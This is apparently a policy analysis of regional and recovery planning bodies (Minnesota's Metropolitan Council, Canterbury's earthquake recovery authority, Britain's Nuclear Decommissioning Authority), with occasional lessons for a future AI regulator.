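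The Council's staff check whether each local plan conforms to the system plans, is consistent with the Council's other policies, and is compatible with the neighbours' plans. The Council can require changes only if a plan fails to conform. Minnesota Statutes' *Review of Comprehensive Plans* (2025) requires the Council to conclude, with written findings, that the plan is "more likely than not" to have a substantial impact on a system plan or to depart substantially from it. A city's plan could fail to conform if it planned for more sewage than the Council expects the city to send to the regional system, according to Metropolitan Council's *Wastewater Review Fact Sheet*. A city that merely disregarded the Council's advice on another subject would get a critical comment.

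The Council has 120 days to finish reviewing a city's plan. If it misses the deadline and the city has not agreed to an extension, the plan counts as approved. An AI developer waiting for a regulator's permission would like the same rule, but an overworked regulator could then approve a dangerous model by missing the deadline.

The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the Council starts counting only when it considers the plan complete. One small city submitted its 2040 plan in December 2019. Staff found that version incomplete, and a second one in 2022. They accepted the plan for review only after the city sent more information in 2025, according to a Metropolitan Council (2025) review record. The Council then had until 9 September 2025 to decide, and that same month it sent out the statements for the next round of plans.

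If a city refuses to make a required change, the Council cannot write the plan itself. It has to wait nine months after the final decision, hold a public hearing and then sue in the local district court. In the meantime, the city cannot lawfully put its unapproved plan into effect.

### Bargaining over Imagine 2050

The most disputed numbers in the new plan are the minimum housing densities. In *Community Designations & Density Requirements*, the Council expects places that receive regional sewers and transport to build densely enough to support those services economically. The minimum is an average across the community, and cities can leave wetlands and some other unbuildable land out of the calculation.

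| Type of community | Examples | Previous minimum (homes per acre) | Imagine 2050 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Minneapolis, Saint Paul | 20 | 25 |
| Urban edge | Bloomington, Roseville | 10 | 14 |
| Suburban | Eagan, Minnetonka | 5 | 7 |
| Suburban edge | Medina, Lake Elmo | 3 for many | 3.5 |
| Rural centre | Jordan, Watertown | 3 | 3 |

The Council first proposed four homes an acre for the suburban edge. Many suburbs there objected, and the Council settled on 3.5, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Met Council scales back plan for more density* (2025). A thousand homes take up 250 acres at four an acre and about 286 at 3.5. Medina's planning director welcomed the reduction but would have preferred no increase.

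The dispute seems rather odd given the suburbs' own 2040 plans. Communities on the suburban edge had already planned for an average of 4.0 homes an acre, according to the Metropolitan Council's *2025 Land Use Policy Supplemental Info*. Some must have planned for less than the average and so had something to lose, but many of the others had probably already planned to meet the new minimum.

The forecasts are also negotiable. Staff discussed them with 20 cities and townships and one county between October 2025 and January 2026, according to a Metropolitan Council (2026) memo on the revisions. Under the amended forecast, the city of Carver grows from 5,241 people in 2020 to 18,800 in 2050.

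### What Lake Elmo wanted

Negotiation failed in Lake Elmo, a mostly rural city about ten miles east of Saint Paul with some 7,000 residents at the time. In February 2002 the city submitted a plan to limit development permanently and keep its rural character. The city turned down three alternatives the Council offered, and the Council then ordered nine changes. The dispute reached the Minnesota Supreme Court, whose decision in *City of Lake Elmo v. Metropolitan Council* (2004) is still a clear account of how far the Council's powers go.

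The Council and Lake Elmo agreed that the city would have about 12,500 residents by 2020 but disagreed about where they would live. The Council wanted new homes built in a small area at a density of at least three per acre, with other land kept almost empty until after 2020 and the rest kept rural. The city wanted to spread them out at no more than 16 homes per 40 acres, preserving the open space in between. At that density, 1,500 homes would need at least 3,750 acres, compared with 500 at the Council's minimum density, so Lake Elmo would have used up its land by 2020.

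The Council ordered Lake Elmo to make room for 9,350 households on the regional sewer by 2040, including 1,500 by 2020, and forecast a population of about 31,600. Lake Elmo planned for none of these connections and meant to rely on individual septic systems and constructed wetlands.

### The test, the evidence and the ruling

At the time, the law let the Council require changes to a plan that "may have" a substantial impact on the system plans or contain a substantial departure from them. An administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes with agencies, found that the plan met both conditions but could only make a recommendation, and the Council made the final decision even though it was a party to the dispute.

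The courts were a stronger check on the Council than they usually are on agencies. American courts normally uphold an agency's findings of fact if the evidence could reasonably support them, but this statute required judges to give the Council's findings no preference and to decide for themselves on the balance of the evidence.

Lake Elmo argued that no statute expressly let the Council dictate how densely people should live, and that the legislature would have said so plainly if it had meant to grant that power. The court replied that the power followed from the Council's statutory duty to forecast growth and plan for it, and from the cities' duty to conform. The city also relied on a provision that bars the Council from making a local government build "a new sewer system". The court held that a connecting pipe is not a complete system, because it does not carry sewage all the way to the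 treatment plant, and that another provision expressly allows the Council to require connections.

On the facts, the departure was easy to show. Lake Elmo's own planner had testified that the two plans were "180 degrees" apart.

Most of the evidence of impact concerned cost. If Lake Elmo did not take its share of growth, the Council would have to put the main sewer elsewhere, which would cost an extra $10 million to $40 million, depending on which of three alternative areas it chose. The city also had three major highways with room for more traffic. Interstate 94 carried 79,000 vehicles a day near Lake Elmo, compared with 171,000 on a busy stretch of Interstate 35W. Neighbouring Woodbury grew by 131% in the 1990s, while Lake Elmo grew by 16.3%.

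The court upheld the order on every point. Divided among 9,350 households, the extra sewer cost comes to between about $1,100 and $4,300 each, and less if the sewer also served people in neighbouring towns. Some residents might gladly have paid that to keep their fields, but the statute gave them no way to offer it, because the only test was whether the city's plan conflicted with the regional systems.

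It also prevented Lake Elmo from using the administrative hearing to question whether the system plans were needed or reasonable. The city could argue that its plan fitted the Council's forecasts, but not that the forecasts were wrong.

### After the ruling

Judging by the Council's later figures, the forecasts for 2040 were much too high. By the time Lake Elmo wrote its next plan, the Council expected 18,200 residents in 2040, 42% fewer than in the disputed order. The city now wanted more growth than that and asked the Council to raise the forecast to 22,300 people, with about 5,460 households on the sewer (Metropolitan Council, *City of Lake Elmo 2040 Comprehensive Plan and Comprehensive Sewer Plan, Review*, 2019). The Council agreed and found that the plan conformed.

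The shorter-term forecast was more accurate. Lake Elmo had no households on the regional sewer in 2010, but it expected 1,558 by 2020, close to the 1,500 in the order. Its total population grew more slowly than either side had predicted, reaching an estimated 10,521 in 2018. The ruling therefore probably changed the form of the city's growth more than the amount. The city had fought development but was now asking for more of it, and the ruling cannot explain that change.

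By 2006, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the legislature had replaced "may have" with "more likely than not", which made the Council's job slightly harder. The Council would very likely still have won against Lake Elmo on departure, since the two plans openly contradicted each other, but the impact would have been harder to prove.

### Effects on growth, housing and costs

Elsewhere, the evidence that the regional plan shapes what people build is mixed. Recent development on the established suburban edge has matched the densities in the 2040 plans. In the "emerging" suburban edge communities further out, builders have fallen short of the required minimum, according to the Metropolitan Council's *Density and Land Use Approaches*. A city can zone land for three homes an acre but cannot make a developer build that many. Plots that have been laid out but not yet built on are denser,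 so the gap may narrow.

Buildings match plans on the established edge, but this does not prove that the Council caused either. In the Metropolitan Council's *What local comprehensive plans tell us about future growth and development*, a Council member notes that cities are exceeding the density requirements, especially in urban centres. A density minimum has little effect on a city that would have exceeded it anyway. It matters most in places like Lake Elmo in 2002, where the city's elected council wanted something else.

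The Council assigns each city served by the sewers a share of the region's need for affordable housing, and the city has to plan for that share. Lake Elmo's share for the 2020s is 989 homes. Planning land for these homes does not pay for them, so the Council also offers grants, worth more than $25 million across nine programmes according to Racket. Critics, including the plaintiffs in at least one lawsuit, say the Council has not pushed wealthy suburbs hard enough, and Racket names Lake Elmo as a city that has avoided the guidelines for years.

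Racket also reports that the region ranks 121st of 230 American metropolitan areas for housing segregation, while Chicago ranks first and Milwaukee third, and describes the Council as a likely factor. That is possible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because the cities differ in many other ways.

The sewer figures from Lake Elmo were estimates for a much larger development than anyone now expects there, so they do not measure a saving that the region actually made. They do show how a regional plan could save money by steering homes towards pipes and roads with spare capacity.

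### The auditor's complaint

The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor (2011) found that public transport in the region worked well but that the people running it did not trust one another. In 2008 the system did better than most of 11 comparable regions on subsidy and operating cost per passenger. But the Council and a board of counties had published different maps of future lines, and relations with the suburban bus companies, which carried about 6% of passengers, took up a lot of staff time. The Auditor traced much of these problems to the governor's appointment of Council members. Local politicians doubted the legitimacy of unelected members, and many thought those members spoke for the governor.

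The auditor recommended a mix of elected and appointed members with staggered terms. Susan Haigh, then the Council's chair, replied that the Council had "considerable credibility" with many transit organisations. Some of the people who told the auditor it lacked credibility were competing with it for money and control, so they were not neutral. But a planner needs their cooperation even if their complaints are unfair.

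Elected politicians had also added to the confusion. A 2002 state law banned any study of a commuter railway between Minneapolis and Northfield, so the Metropolitan Council could not consider whether the line was a good idea.

Critics later had more to complain about. The Council's Southwest light rail extension is about ten years late and will cost $2.86 billion, according to Racket.

### Six ways to choose a council

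In 2023 the legislature set up the 17-member Metropolitan Governance Task Force to study the Council's governance. With two members absent, the task force agreed unanimously that accountability was the basic problem, but it could not agree on a remedy. It voted 14 to 3 to send the legislature all six of its members' proposals, which its *Report to the Legislature* (2024) sets out.

| Proposal from | Who would choose the members |
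|---|---|
| Senator Scott Dibble | Voters elect 16 and the governor appoints three; a second body of local officials shares the planning and can veto major actions |
| Senator Eric Pratt (first) | Counties, cities and townships choose 40 of their own elected officials |
| Senator Eric Pratt (second) | Counties choose seven commissioners; the governor picks 33 others from local nominees |
| Commissioner Marion Greene | Voters elect everyone |
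| Mayor James Hovland | The governor, from three finalists in each district, for staggered terms |
| Mary Pattock | The governor appoints mayors and other local leaders; voters elect a separate transit board |

Part of the case for change is that the Council can levy taxes. It had a budget of $1.4 billion at the time, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Group tasked with reforming Met Council offers lawmakers six options* (2024). Residents who object to a tax can vote only against the governor, whom they may support for other reasons. Each district member represents about 197,500 people, few of whom could have helped choose that member.

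Six task force members wrote a minority report in favour of a council of local officials. They argued that direct elections would attract money from interest groups and that few people would vote. They cited Portland, Oregon, whose elected regional council has had tensions with local governments. A council of local officials would at least consist of people residents already know and can remove.

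But a council of local officials might also find it hard to ask much of its members. The suburban edge cities lobbied the Council's appointed members and got their density requirement reduced. With votes on the Council, they might have prevented any increase. On the other hand, officials from Woodbury and Cottage Grove, which had taken far more growth than Lake Elmo, would have had good reason to vote against Lake Elmo in 2002.

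Hovland's proposal addresses a narrower problem, which is that a new governor could replace every member at once. A governor's panel had recommended much the same in 2020: appointed members, staggered four-year terms and more local officials on the nominating committee. Staggered terms would protect a 25-year plan from sudden changes, but a new governor would have to work for a time with members chosen by the last one.

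The legislature has adopted none of these models. In an earlier attempt at reform in 2018, the Senate passed a bill to fill the Council with local elected officials, according to Minnesota Senate Republicans' *Sen. Pratt, MN Senate pass bipartisan Met Council reform*. The governor, who would have lost the power to appoint members, vetoed the bill (Minnesota Legislature, 2018). In 2024 the chairs of the two transport committees set aside changes to the Council's governance for the time being, Eden Prairie Local News reported. Lawmakers instead restricted how the Council could spend a new sales tax and required it to consult the state transport department about major transit projects.

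A 2025 House bill would have introduced staggered terms and required a governor who rejected the nominating committee's finalists to explain why in writing, according to Griffin (2025), a legislative analyst. A bipartisan Senate bill on the Council's governance died that session or the next without amendment, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

The old rules therefore still apply, and all 17 members' terms end with the governor's present term in January 2027. The governor must fill the district seats by 1 March. The new council must hold 188 local governments to Imagine 2050 when their plans arrive at the end of 2028, but none of its members will have helped adopt it unless the governor reappoints some of the present ones.

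## The Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Authority

The Metropolitan Council has to sue a city that refuses to change its plan. In New Zealand, from 2011 to 2016, a government minister could change a council's plan himself by publishing a notice. Parliament gave him this power, and many others, after a series of earthquakes wrecked much of Christchurch, the largest city in the Canterbury region. A new department, the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Authority, advised him, held further powers of its own and spent about $4 billion in five years. (All sums in this section are in New Zealand dollars.)

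The first big earthquake struck Canterbury on 4 September 2010, and another on 22 February 2011 killed 185 people. The earthquakes injured about 5,800 people, damaged more than 100,000 homes and destroyed much of the city centre, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Authority* (2017). The region had 21 earthquakes above magnitude 5 between February 2011 and April 2016, so officials often planned for land that might soon move again.

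At first the government relied on an advisory commission that included three local mayors. After the February earthquake, it concluded that no existing institution could handle a disaster of this size, according to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Bill*. Ministers created the Authority on 29 March, 35 days after the earthquake, and Parliament passed the bill under urgency in April.

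### A department under a minister

Ministers considered making the Authority a Crown agent, roughly New Zealand's version of an independent statutory body. A minister appoints a Crown agent's board but must put any direction to it in writing. Ministers instead chose an ordinary government department because it gave them more central control and could act faster. The State Services Commissioner, a senior official, appointed the department's chief executive, but the minister had little need to make the appointment himself because a department must carry out all of its minister's lawful instructions.

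Parliament also gave the strongest planning powers to the minister, Gerry Brownlee, rather than to the Authority. He made most of the contested decisions himself, so the act needed no rule on when he could override the Authority. The chief executive ran the practical work, such as demolitions, road closures and land purchases.

The main organisations under direction were three local councils, one regional council and the companies they controlled. New Zealand Parliament's *Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Act 2011* (2011) allowed the minister to direct a council to take or stop any action, or to make or not make a decision. He could not set its rates, the local property tax. If a council missed a deadline he had set for one of its functions, he could take over the function with a "call-in notice". This was a step-in power like the Queensland Coordinator-General's, except that the minister had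 to return the function once the need had passed, and the council could appeal to the High Court.

### The strategy and the plans

The act provided for a shared plan at two levels. The chief executive had nine months to draft a recovery strategy for the whole area, after consulting the councils and Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, the tribal council of the region's main Māori tribe, and holding at least one public hearing. The government then approved it by order. Recovery plans for particular places or subjects sat below the strategy. The minister decided who would write each one and could make any changes he thought fit, as long as he gave reasons.

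Suppose a recovery plan reserved a city block for a park, while the council's own plan allowed offices there. The council could not grant discretionary approval to an office project that was inconsistent with the recovery plan. If the recovery plan required the council to delete its rule on offices, the council had to do so as soon as practicable, without a hearing.

Parliament required Christchurch City Council to lead the drafting of the city centre plan. But the Office of the Auditor-General describes the plan published in July 2012 as one the Authority prepared, which suggests that the council had lost control of it by then. The strategy, approved in May 2012, settled less than Parliament had expected and left open many decisions about where and when people could rebuild, partly because aftershocks were continuing.

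The minister could also bypass both levels. Section 27 of the act let him suspend, amend or revoke a council's plan by public notice, or cancel an existing planning permission. He owed no compensation for doing so, and nobody could appeal his decisions.

### Buildings, land and other acts of Parliament

Before demolishing a building, the chief executive wrote to the owner, who had ten days to say whether they would do the work themselves and by when. If they did not reply, or the chief executive thought their timetable was too slow, the Authority could send in its own contractors. The owner of a dangerous building got no compensation and could receive the bill, which became a charge on the land. If the Authority had to pull down a sound building to reach the dangerous one, the state compensated the sound building's owner.

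Compulsory purchase was also quick. The minister published a notice of intention, and nobody had a right to object. A proclamation was then published, and the state owned the land 14 days later. The minister himself decided the compensation after considering a registered valuer's estimate of the market value, and a shopkeeper could not claim for lost trade.

The widest power let ministers change other acts of Parliament by order and backdate the changes to the first earthquake. Those acts included the Commerce Act 1986, New Zealand's competition law. Ministers could not change the rules on detention, the electoral and constitutional acts, the Bill of Rights or the act under which people sought judicial review.

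| Power | Who used it | Legal test | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery strategy | Chief executive drafted; government approved | Necessary for the act's purposes | None |
| Recovery plans | Minister | Necessary for the act's purposes | None against the plan |
| Changing council plans | Minister | Necessary for the act's purposes | None |
| Demolition | Chief executive | Necessary for the act's purposes | On compensation only |
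| Compulsory purchase | Minister, then a proclamation | Necessary for the act's purposes | On compensation only |
| Modifying other acts | Ministers, by order | Reasonably necessary or expedient | None |

The last row is odd because the minister could change a town plan only if the minister considered it necessary, but the government could change an act of Parliament if that was merely expedient.

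Parliament also created a four-person panel, including a lawyer or former High Court judge, to review drafts of these orders. The panel normally had three working days to examine each draft. It was not very independent, because the minister appointed its members and could dismiss them by letter. However, he had to publish its advice and present it to Parliament, which could disallow the order. He also had to report every three months on how he and the chief executive had used their powers, and review the act every year. The act would expire after five years.

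### The urban limit and the airport

Judicial review was the strongest safeguard. The first big case arose from a dispute that began before the earthquakes. In 2007 the councils had proposed an urban limit, a line beyond which Christchurch's suburbs could not spread before 2041. They also wanted to keep houses out of the noisiest area around the airport. Landowners who wanted to build objected, and about 50 appeals went to the Environment Court, which hears planning cases.

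After the earthquakes, the councils asked the court to postpone the appeals because they needed their planners for recovery work. The court refused. It also held hearings in Queenstown because it thought no venue in Christchurch was suitable, so council staff had to travel to another part of the South Island for hearings about their own suburbs.

Brownlee stopped the appeals in October 2011. He used section 27 to add two chapters to the regional planning policy and revoke the councils' proposal, which left the Environment Court with nothing to decide. One chapter fixed the airport noise zone but exempted Kaiapoi, a badly damaged town that needed new houses. The other set the urban limit and made room for 47,225 homes. Officials had advised him only to suspend the proposal, but he wanted to leave no doubt that the appeals were over.

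Independent Fisheries and other landowners went to the High Court, which set both chapters aside in July 2012. They argued that the minister was using the earthquakes to win an old planning fight. The numbers gave them some support, since the government had marked only about 7,250 homes for clearance, less than a sixth of the homes in the new chapter. (Other estimates put the number of severely damaged or destroyed homes at 12,000 to 20,000.)

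The landowners won again that December, but on narrower grounds. In *Canterbury Regional Council v Independent Fisheries Limited* (2012), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand held that giving people certainty about planning could be one of the act's purposes, because the act defined recovery to include enhancement. The court also rejected the argument that the minister could never use section 27 to end a court case.

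Brownlee lost because of how the court interpreted the word "necessary". His lawyers had argued, at least at first, that it meant expedient or desirable, while the landowners' lawyers argued that it meant indispensable. The court chose a middle meaning, that the circumstances must require the use of the power. A minister who could get the same result in another way had to consider that alternative first. A month before Brownlee's decisions, the Authority had published its draft strategy, which promised a land-use plan open to public comment. He called his urban limit chapter a "neat solution", but neither he nor his officials explained why the slower process would not work.

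*Independent Fisheries Limited and Clearwater Land Holdings Limited* records that the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused to hear the landowners, who wanted the High Court's broader reasoning restored. A better-prepared minister could therefore still have ended the appeals lawfully. If Congress applied the same test to an emergency power to halt AI models, an official would have to consider narrower measures before using it.

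The High Court's decision in July had already revived the councils' proposal and the appeals. In November 2012, days before the Court of Appeal hearing, Brownlee changed his approach and directed the regional council to write a land-use recovery plan. The plan came out in December 2013, 26 months after his original notices. The delay probably did less harm than might be expected, because nobody had challenged his separate changes to local plans to open land for housing, and the councils could already use the undisputed parts of their proposal. The Court of Appeal saw no evidence that the High Court's decision had disrupted the recovery.

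### Half price in the red zone

The government bypassed the act's planning procedures for its most expensive decision. After another earthquake in June 2011, a committee of senior ministers divided greater Christchurch into four zones, including a red zone where owners might not be able to rebuild for years. The state offered to buy insured homes there at their full 2007 valuation and gave owners nine months to decide. They could sell the house and land and hand over their insurance claims, or sell only the land and keep the claim on the house.

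Owners of uninsured homes and bare land received no offer until September 2012, when the state offered them half the 2007 value of their land and nothing for any building. Suppose the land was worth $150,000 and the house $250,000. An insured owner could get the full $400,000, while an uninsured owner, or someone who owned an identical plot with no house, could get $75,000.

The government had some reason to pay uninsured owners less than insured ones. It took over the insured owners' claims and could recover part of its money from insurers, and paying everyone in full might have discouraged people from buying insurance. But the second reason did not apply to owners of bare land, who could not have bought the insurance because the state's earthquake cover came only with private fire insurance on a home.

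A group of 46 owners called Quake Outcasts went to court, as did Fowler Developments, a company with 11 plots. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Quake Outcasts v The Minister for Canterbury Earthquake Recovery* (2015) sets out the earlier rulings. The High Court found both the creation of the red zone and the half-price offers unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed only about the offers.

The Supreme Court ruled for the owners by three judges to two in March 2015. According to the court's press summary, *Quake Outcasts v Minister for Canterbury Earthquake Recovery* (2015), the majority rejected the government's claim that it had only given people information about their land. The majority found that ministers had made important recovery decisions, for which Parliament had set a procedure. Ministers could not have waited for the full strategy, but the act let them write a recovery plan first.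 Without a recovery plan, the chief executive had no lawful power to make the purchases.

The majority held that insurance was relevant to the price but could not decide it alone. The government also had to consider that many insured owners would get more than their insured value, that owners without insurance had waited much longer for an offer, and that people still in the red zone were living in very difficult conditions. Both dissenting judges thought that the government could buy the land without a recovery plan. One of them, William Young, would also have let the government base new offers on insurance.

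The lawful route could have taken only a few weeks, because outside the city centre the act required the minister only to publish a draft recovery plan and invite written comments by a deadline he could set himself. That delay would have been a real burden for families in damaged houses, but a fairly small one compared with the nine months they then had to consider the offer.

By 2015 it was too late to make a recovery plan for the red zone decisions, and the court did not formally declare them unlawful. It did declare the September 2012 decisions unlawful and ordered the minister and the chief executive to reconsider them, but it did not set a price. The owners returned to the High Court of New Zealand in July 2016, in *Quake Outcasts v Minister for Canterbury Earthquake Recovery* (2016). By then more than five years had passed since the zoning, and the act had expired.

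### Fast at first

The Authority did its best work early. The Office of the Auditor-General found that it had effectively managed the cordon around the city centre and the demolition of dangerous buildings. The Authority also gathered the evidence about land damage that ministers needed, worked well with the councils on the strategy, and helped start a temporary stadium and a shopping centre. These jobs were urgent and had fairly obvious goals, so a body with the power to give orders could finish them quickly.

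Rebuilding was harder. The Authority had expected mainly to lead and coordinate other organisations, but it ended up responsible for 24 major programmes and more than 130 projects. Nearly all of its large city-centre projects ran late. The unit in charge of them was part of the Authority but reported separately to the minister, which confused the people who dealt with it.

Disputes with Christchurch City Council also delayed work, including repairs to pipes and roads. The auditor thought neither side was open enough with the other, and they had not properly agreed who would pay for what. The minister could direct the council to act, but he had no power over its rates, so he still needed its agreement on much of the funding.

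The Authority had 331 staff by June 2015, compared with an original forecast of 55. Administration and support made up about 39% of its running costs that year, compared with 5% to 25% at other small agencies. The auditor thought this expensive but not unreasonable for such difficult work. The Authority was also slow to set up financial controls, and loose purchasing controls in parts of the red zone created a risk of fraud. An investigation into the Authority was still under way in March 2017 (Boot, 2017, *Conflict of interest awareness important as CERA probe continues*).

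Parliament's control over the money was weaker than the law intended. Departments are supposed to spend only what Parliament has approved for each purpose, and the Authority broke that rule in every financial year except its last. The largest breach was $1.04 billion, in the year that ministers announced the red zone purchases. A general supply act covered those purchases until Parliament could approve them specifically, and the auditor accepted that as lawful. Better planning could have prevented some of the later breaches.

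Public trust fell as the Authority spent more on communications. At its peak it had 36 communications staff, while similar agencies had between two and eight. Only about 30% of residents were satisfied with their opportunities to influence recovery decisions. The auditor suggests that some of the decline in trust was natural, because people grow weary after a disaster. Weariness is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the same residents became more satisfied with the city council's information over the same period, and eventually more satisfied with it than with the Authority's.

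The Authority's own targets don't help much in judging its performance. In 2013 it aimed for every partner organisation's chief executive to be satisfied with its contribution to the economic recovery, and 69% of the partners' representatives said they were. The next year it lowered the target to a majority and reported meeting it without giving the figure, and after that it stopped reporting the measure.

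In *Report into CERA effectiveness misses the point*, Brownlee (2017) called the audit unbalanced and complained that it did not compare the Authority with recovery agencies abroad. The auditor had considered such comparisons but found the disasters and the agencies too different. Brownlee also blamed the auditor for not spotting problems sooner. That complaint is weaker, because the auditor's office had warned in 2012 that public bodies might become confused about their roles.

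### Five years and out

The sunset clause affected decisions well before the act expired. Brownlee told the court in the Independent Fisheries case that he had wanted an urban limit the councils could accept, because they would inherit it in 2016. This is an advantage of a fixed end date, because a minister with permanent powers would have had less reason to care what the councils thought.

The deadline also caused problems. Skilled people were reluctant to join an organisation that would soon close, so the Authority spent heavily on recruiting and keeping staff. It never stated clearly what it would achieve in its five years, and it did not produce a transition plan until 2014. The next year it moved into the prime minister's department to prepare for closure.

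The act expired on 19 April 2016, as Parliament had scheduled, but the recovery was not finished. The Greater Christchurch Regeneration Act 2016 replaced it that day. Parliament had done much the same in 2011, when it replaced a weaker, temporary earthquake act from the previous year. Both times, the time limit meant ministers had to go back to Parliament to get special powers, but it did not settle whether the government should keep them.

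Cabinet divided the Authority's work among several organisations, and the auditor found that the handover had gone well. Ōtākaro Limited, a state-owned company, took charge of the government's investments in the city centre. The government and the city council both appointed members to the board of a second new body, Regenerate Christchurch.

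## British bodies that plan for companies: nuclear clean-up and electricity

In Queensland, Minnesota and Canterbury, the planning body mostly gave orders to councils. Two British bodies plan work that companies carry out, which is closer to what an AI authority would do. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, set up in 2005, is responsible for cleaning up 17 nuclear sites and paid private companies for years to run them. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), publicly owned since 2024, plans an energy system owned mostly by private companies.

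### The Energy Act 2004

The *Energy Act 2004* gives the Authority between seven and 13 members. The responsible minister, now the Energy Secretary, appoints the chair and the other non-executive members. They choose the chief executive, subject to the minister's approval. The minister must consult the Scottish government before making or approving any of these appointments.

The Authority becomes responsible for a site when the minister designates it and presents the direction to Parliament. If a private company controls the site, it has to consent. Miliband (2026) told Parliament in *Direction to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* that EDF had agreed to the designation of Hunterston B, a closed power station in Scotland. An owner has good reason to agree when a site has stopped earning money and will need decades of work. A frontier developer would be much less likely to consent to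 limits on its best product.

Whoever controls a designated site must write plans for it when the Authority requires them, change them on demand, carry out the approved version and give the Authority the information it needs. The company's majority shareholder must also obey directions meant to make the company comply. If either refuses, the Authority can ask a court for an injunction. Formally, the Authority has all four features of a single directing body and can use its powers on companies.

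Under the act, the Authority can give such directions only to carry out its strategy or annual plan. It must pay the costs at sites that were in public hands when it took them on. It can also agree by contract to release a company from the duty to obey.

Ministers have strong control over the Authority. They approve its strategy, which it must review at least every five years, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2019). The Energy Secretary also approves each annual plan and provides much of the money. For 2010–11, the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Determination under section 31(4) (c) of the Energy Act 2004* (2010) set the government's contribution at £1.69 billion and expected another £1.25 billion from the Authority's commercial income. A minister who disliked part of the strategy could therefore delay that part by paying for less work.

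### From the strategy to the contractor's fee

The strategy sets out the condition each site must reach, the work required, how long it should take and what it should cost. Each site company then writes a "lifetime plan" detailing the work, schedule and costs, and the Authority's annual plan sets out the work and spending for the coming year.

Suppose the strategy requires an old power station to be safe enough to seal up for 80 years while its radiation decays. The lifetime plan lists the ponds to drain and the asbestos to remove. The annual plan includes money to drain one pond, and the contract pays a fee once that pond is dry.

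Until recently, three parties shared this work at most sites. The Authority owned the site, and a site company employed the staff and held the nuclear licence. A group of private companies, the "parent body", won a competition to own the site company for the length of a contract and supplied its senior managers. The idea was to bring in private expertise without selling the sites.

### The Magnox competition

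In 2012 the Authority invited bids to run two research sites and ten power stations with Magnox reactors, an early British design. The National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority’s Magnox contract* (2017) gives the contract's estimated value as up to £6.2 billion over 14 years, making it one of the largest the government had ever put out to tender.

Four groups bid. According to the Holliday Inquiry (2021), led by Steve Holliday, a former chief executive of National Grid, evaluators had to give more than 2,800 scores because the scheme for comparing bids had 700 requirements and at least 20 scoring methods. Cavendish Fluor Partnership won with 86.48% and took over in September 2014. The runner-up, a partnership of Energy Solutions and Bechtel, scored 85.42%.

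Energy Solutions, which had been running the ten power stations, sued. In July 2016 the High Court ruled that the Authority had chosen the wrong winner. Cavendish Fluor had failed requirements that should have excluded it, and evaluators had changed scores to keep it in the competition. They had also kept as few records as possible. Holliday found no bias towards Cavendish Fluor and thought the evaluators had wanted to keep the competition going. This is plausible because some of the compulsory requirements were not critical to the work, but the changed scores still disadvantaged the bidders who had met them.

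The Authority settled in March 2017, paying £85 million to Energy Solutions and £12.3 million to Bechtel. After adding advisers' fees and staff time, the National Audit Office put the cost to taxpayers at more than £122 million.

### What the Authority did not know

The responsible minister announced the early end of the contract on the same day as the settlements, but the contract ended for a different reason. The sites had turned out to need far more work than the contract covered.

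The contract set a target cost, and the contractor would keep half of any saving below it or lose a quarter of any excess from its fee. In June 2016 the two sides informally agreed on a target of £5.45 billion, which would have earned the contractor £291 million. The Authority expected the work to cost £558 million more than that, which would have cut the fee by about £140 million, to about £152 million.

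A formula like this rewards efficiency only if the target is accurate. If the Authority had set it £100 million too high, the contractor could have gained £50 million without working more efficiently. A target £100 million too low would have cost a perfectly efficient contractor £25 million.

The Authority was in a poor position to set an accurate target. It gave bidders a description of the sites that had to predict their condition about 18 months ahead. It did not independently check the assumptions behind the description for ten of the 12 sites, and the team that ran the competition didn't think that checking the description was its job. Six sites were behind schedule when the contract began, and Bradwell, in Essex, was four years late. Holliday found that the Authority knew of delays at some important sites but found no evidence that it had considered what they meant for the contract.

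Cavendish Fluor had bid £3.8 billion. By 2017 the expected cost was £6.0 billion, for three reasons:

| Reason | Increase |
|---|---|
| Over-optimistic assumptions about the state of the sites | £1.2 billion |
| Waste and asbestos that the Authority said nobody could measure beforehand | £0.7 billion |
| Work the bidder should have noticed on its site visits | £0.3 billion |

The Authority had expected most of this. It had set aside about £1 billion for the first item and knew that waste and asbestos would cost something, but about £0.5 billion was unexpected. It never established where that money had gone. Its original description may have been wrong, or the previous contractor may have done less than it should have between 2012 and 2014. In March 2017 the Authority's own auditors warned that it might have paid for work that the contractor had wrongly reported as finished. An AI authority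 that relied on developers' reports of their own tests could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to put government evaluators inside the companies.

The contract allowed a year to correct the description and the price, but the two sides were still arguing after two and a half years. Cavendish Fluor submitted 95 requests for changes that affected the cost, most of them in the last two months before an extended deadline. By January 2017 the Authority's lawyers were warning of a significant risk that the changes were too large to make without a new competition. In March the Authority's board decided to end the contract nine years early. Procurement law limits how much a contract can change without a new competition, which makes contracts awkward for a planner, who usually learns most about the work after it has begun.

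### Why the checks failed

Two internal audits and four outside reviews had rated the competition green or amber-green, but none examined whether the scoring was lawful. The Holliday Inquiry concluded that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority was mainly looking for reassurance. The Public Accounts Committee also blamed the Treasury and the energy department for approving an "overly complex and opaque" process, as the Authority's *PAC Recommendation Responses October 2021* (2021) records.

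The board did not get the information it needed about the lawsuit. About six weeks before the trial on liability, the Authority's leading barrister advised that it was more likely to lose than win, but nobody gave the board this assessment. The chief executive believed that settling would set a bad precedent. An earlier settlement might have been cheaper, though Holliday said that nobody could guarantee one.

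Ministers had ample formal power, since they had approved the award and could have refused the money, but this power was of little use because they heard of problems only after the money had been spent. They relied on the Authority for facts that it had not checked with its contractors. The government-owned company that oversaw the Authority for them had little independent information and was also supposed to help the Authority get approvals. The department knew that costs would rise but did not find out by how much for nearly two years.

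Holliday published his findings in March 2021, six and a half years after the contract began. Former executives of the Authority had delayed publication by almost two years with an unsuccessful legal challenge.

### Public ownership

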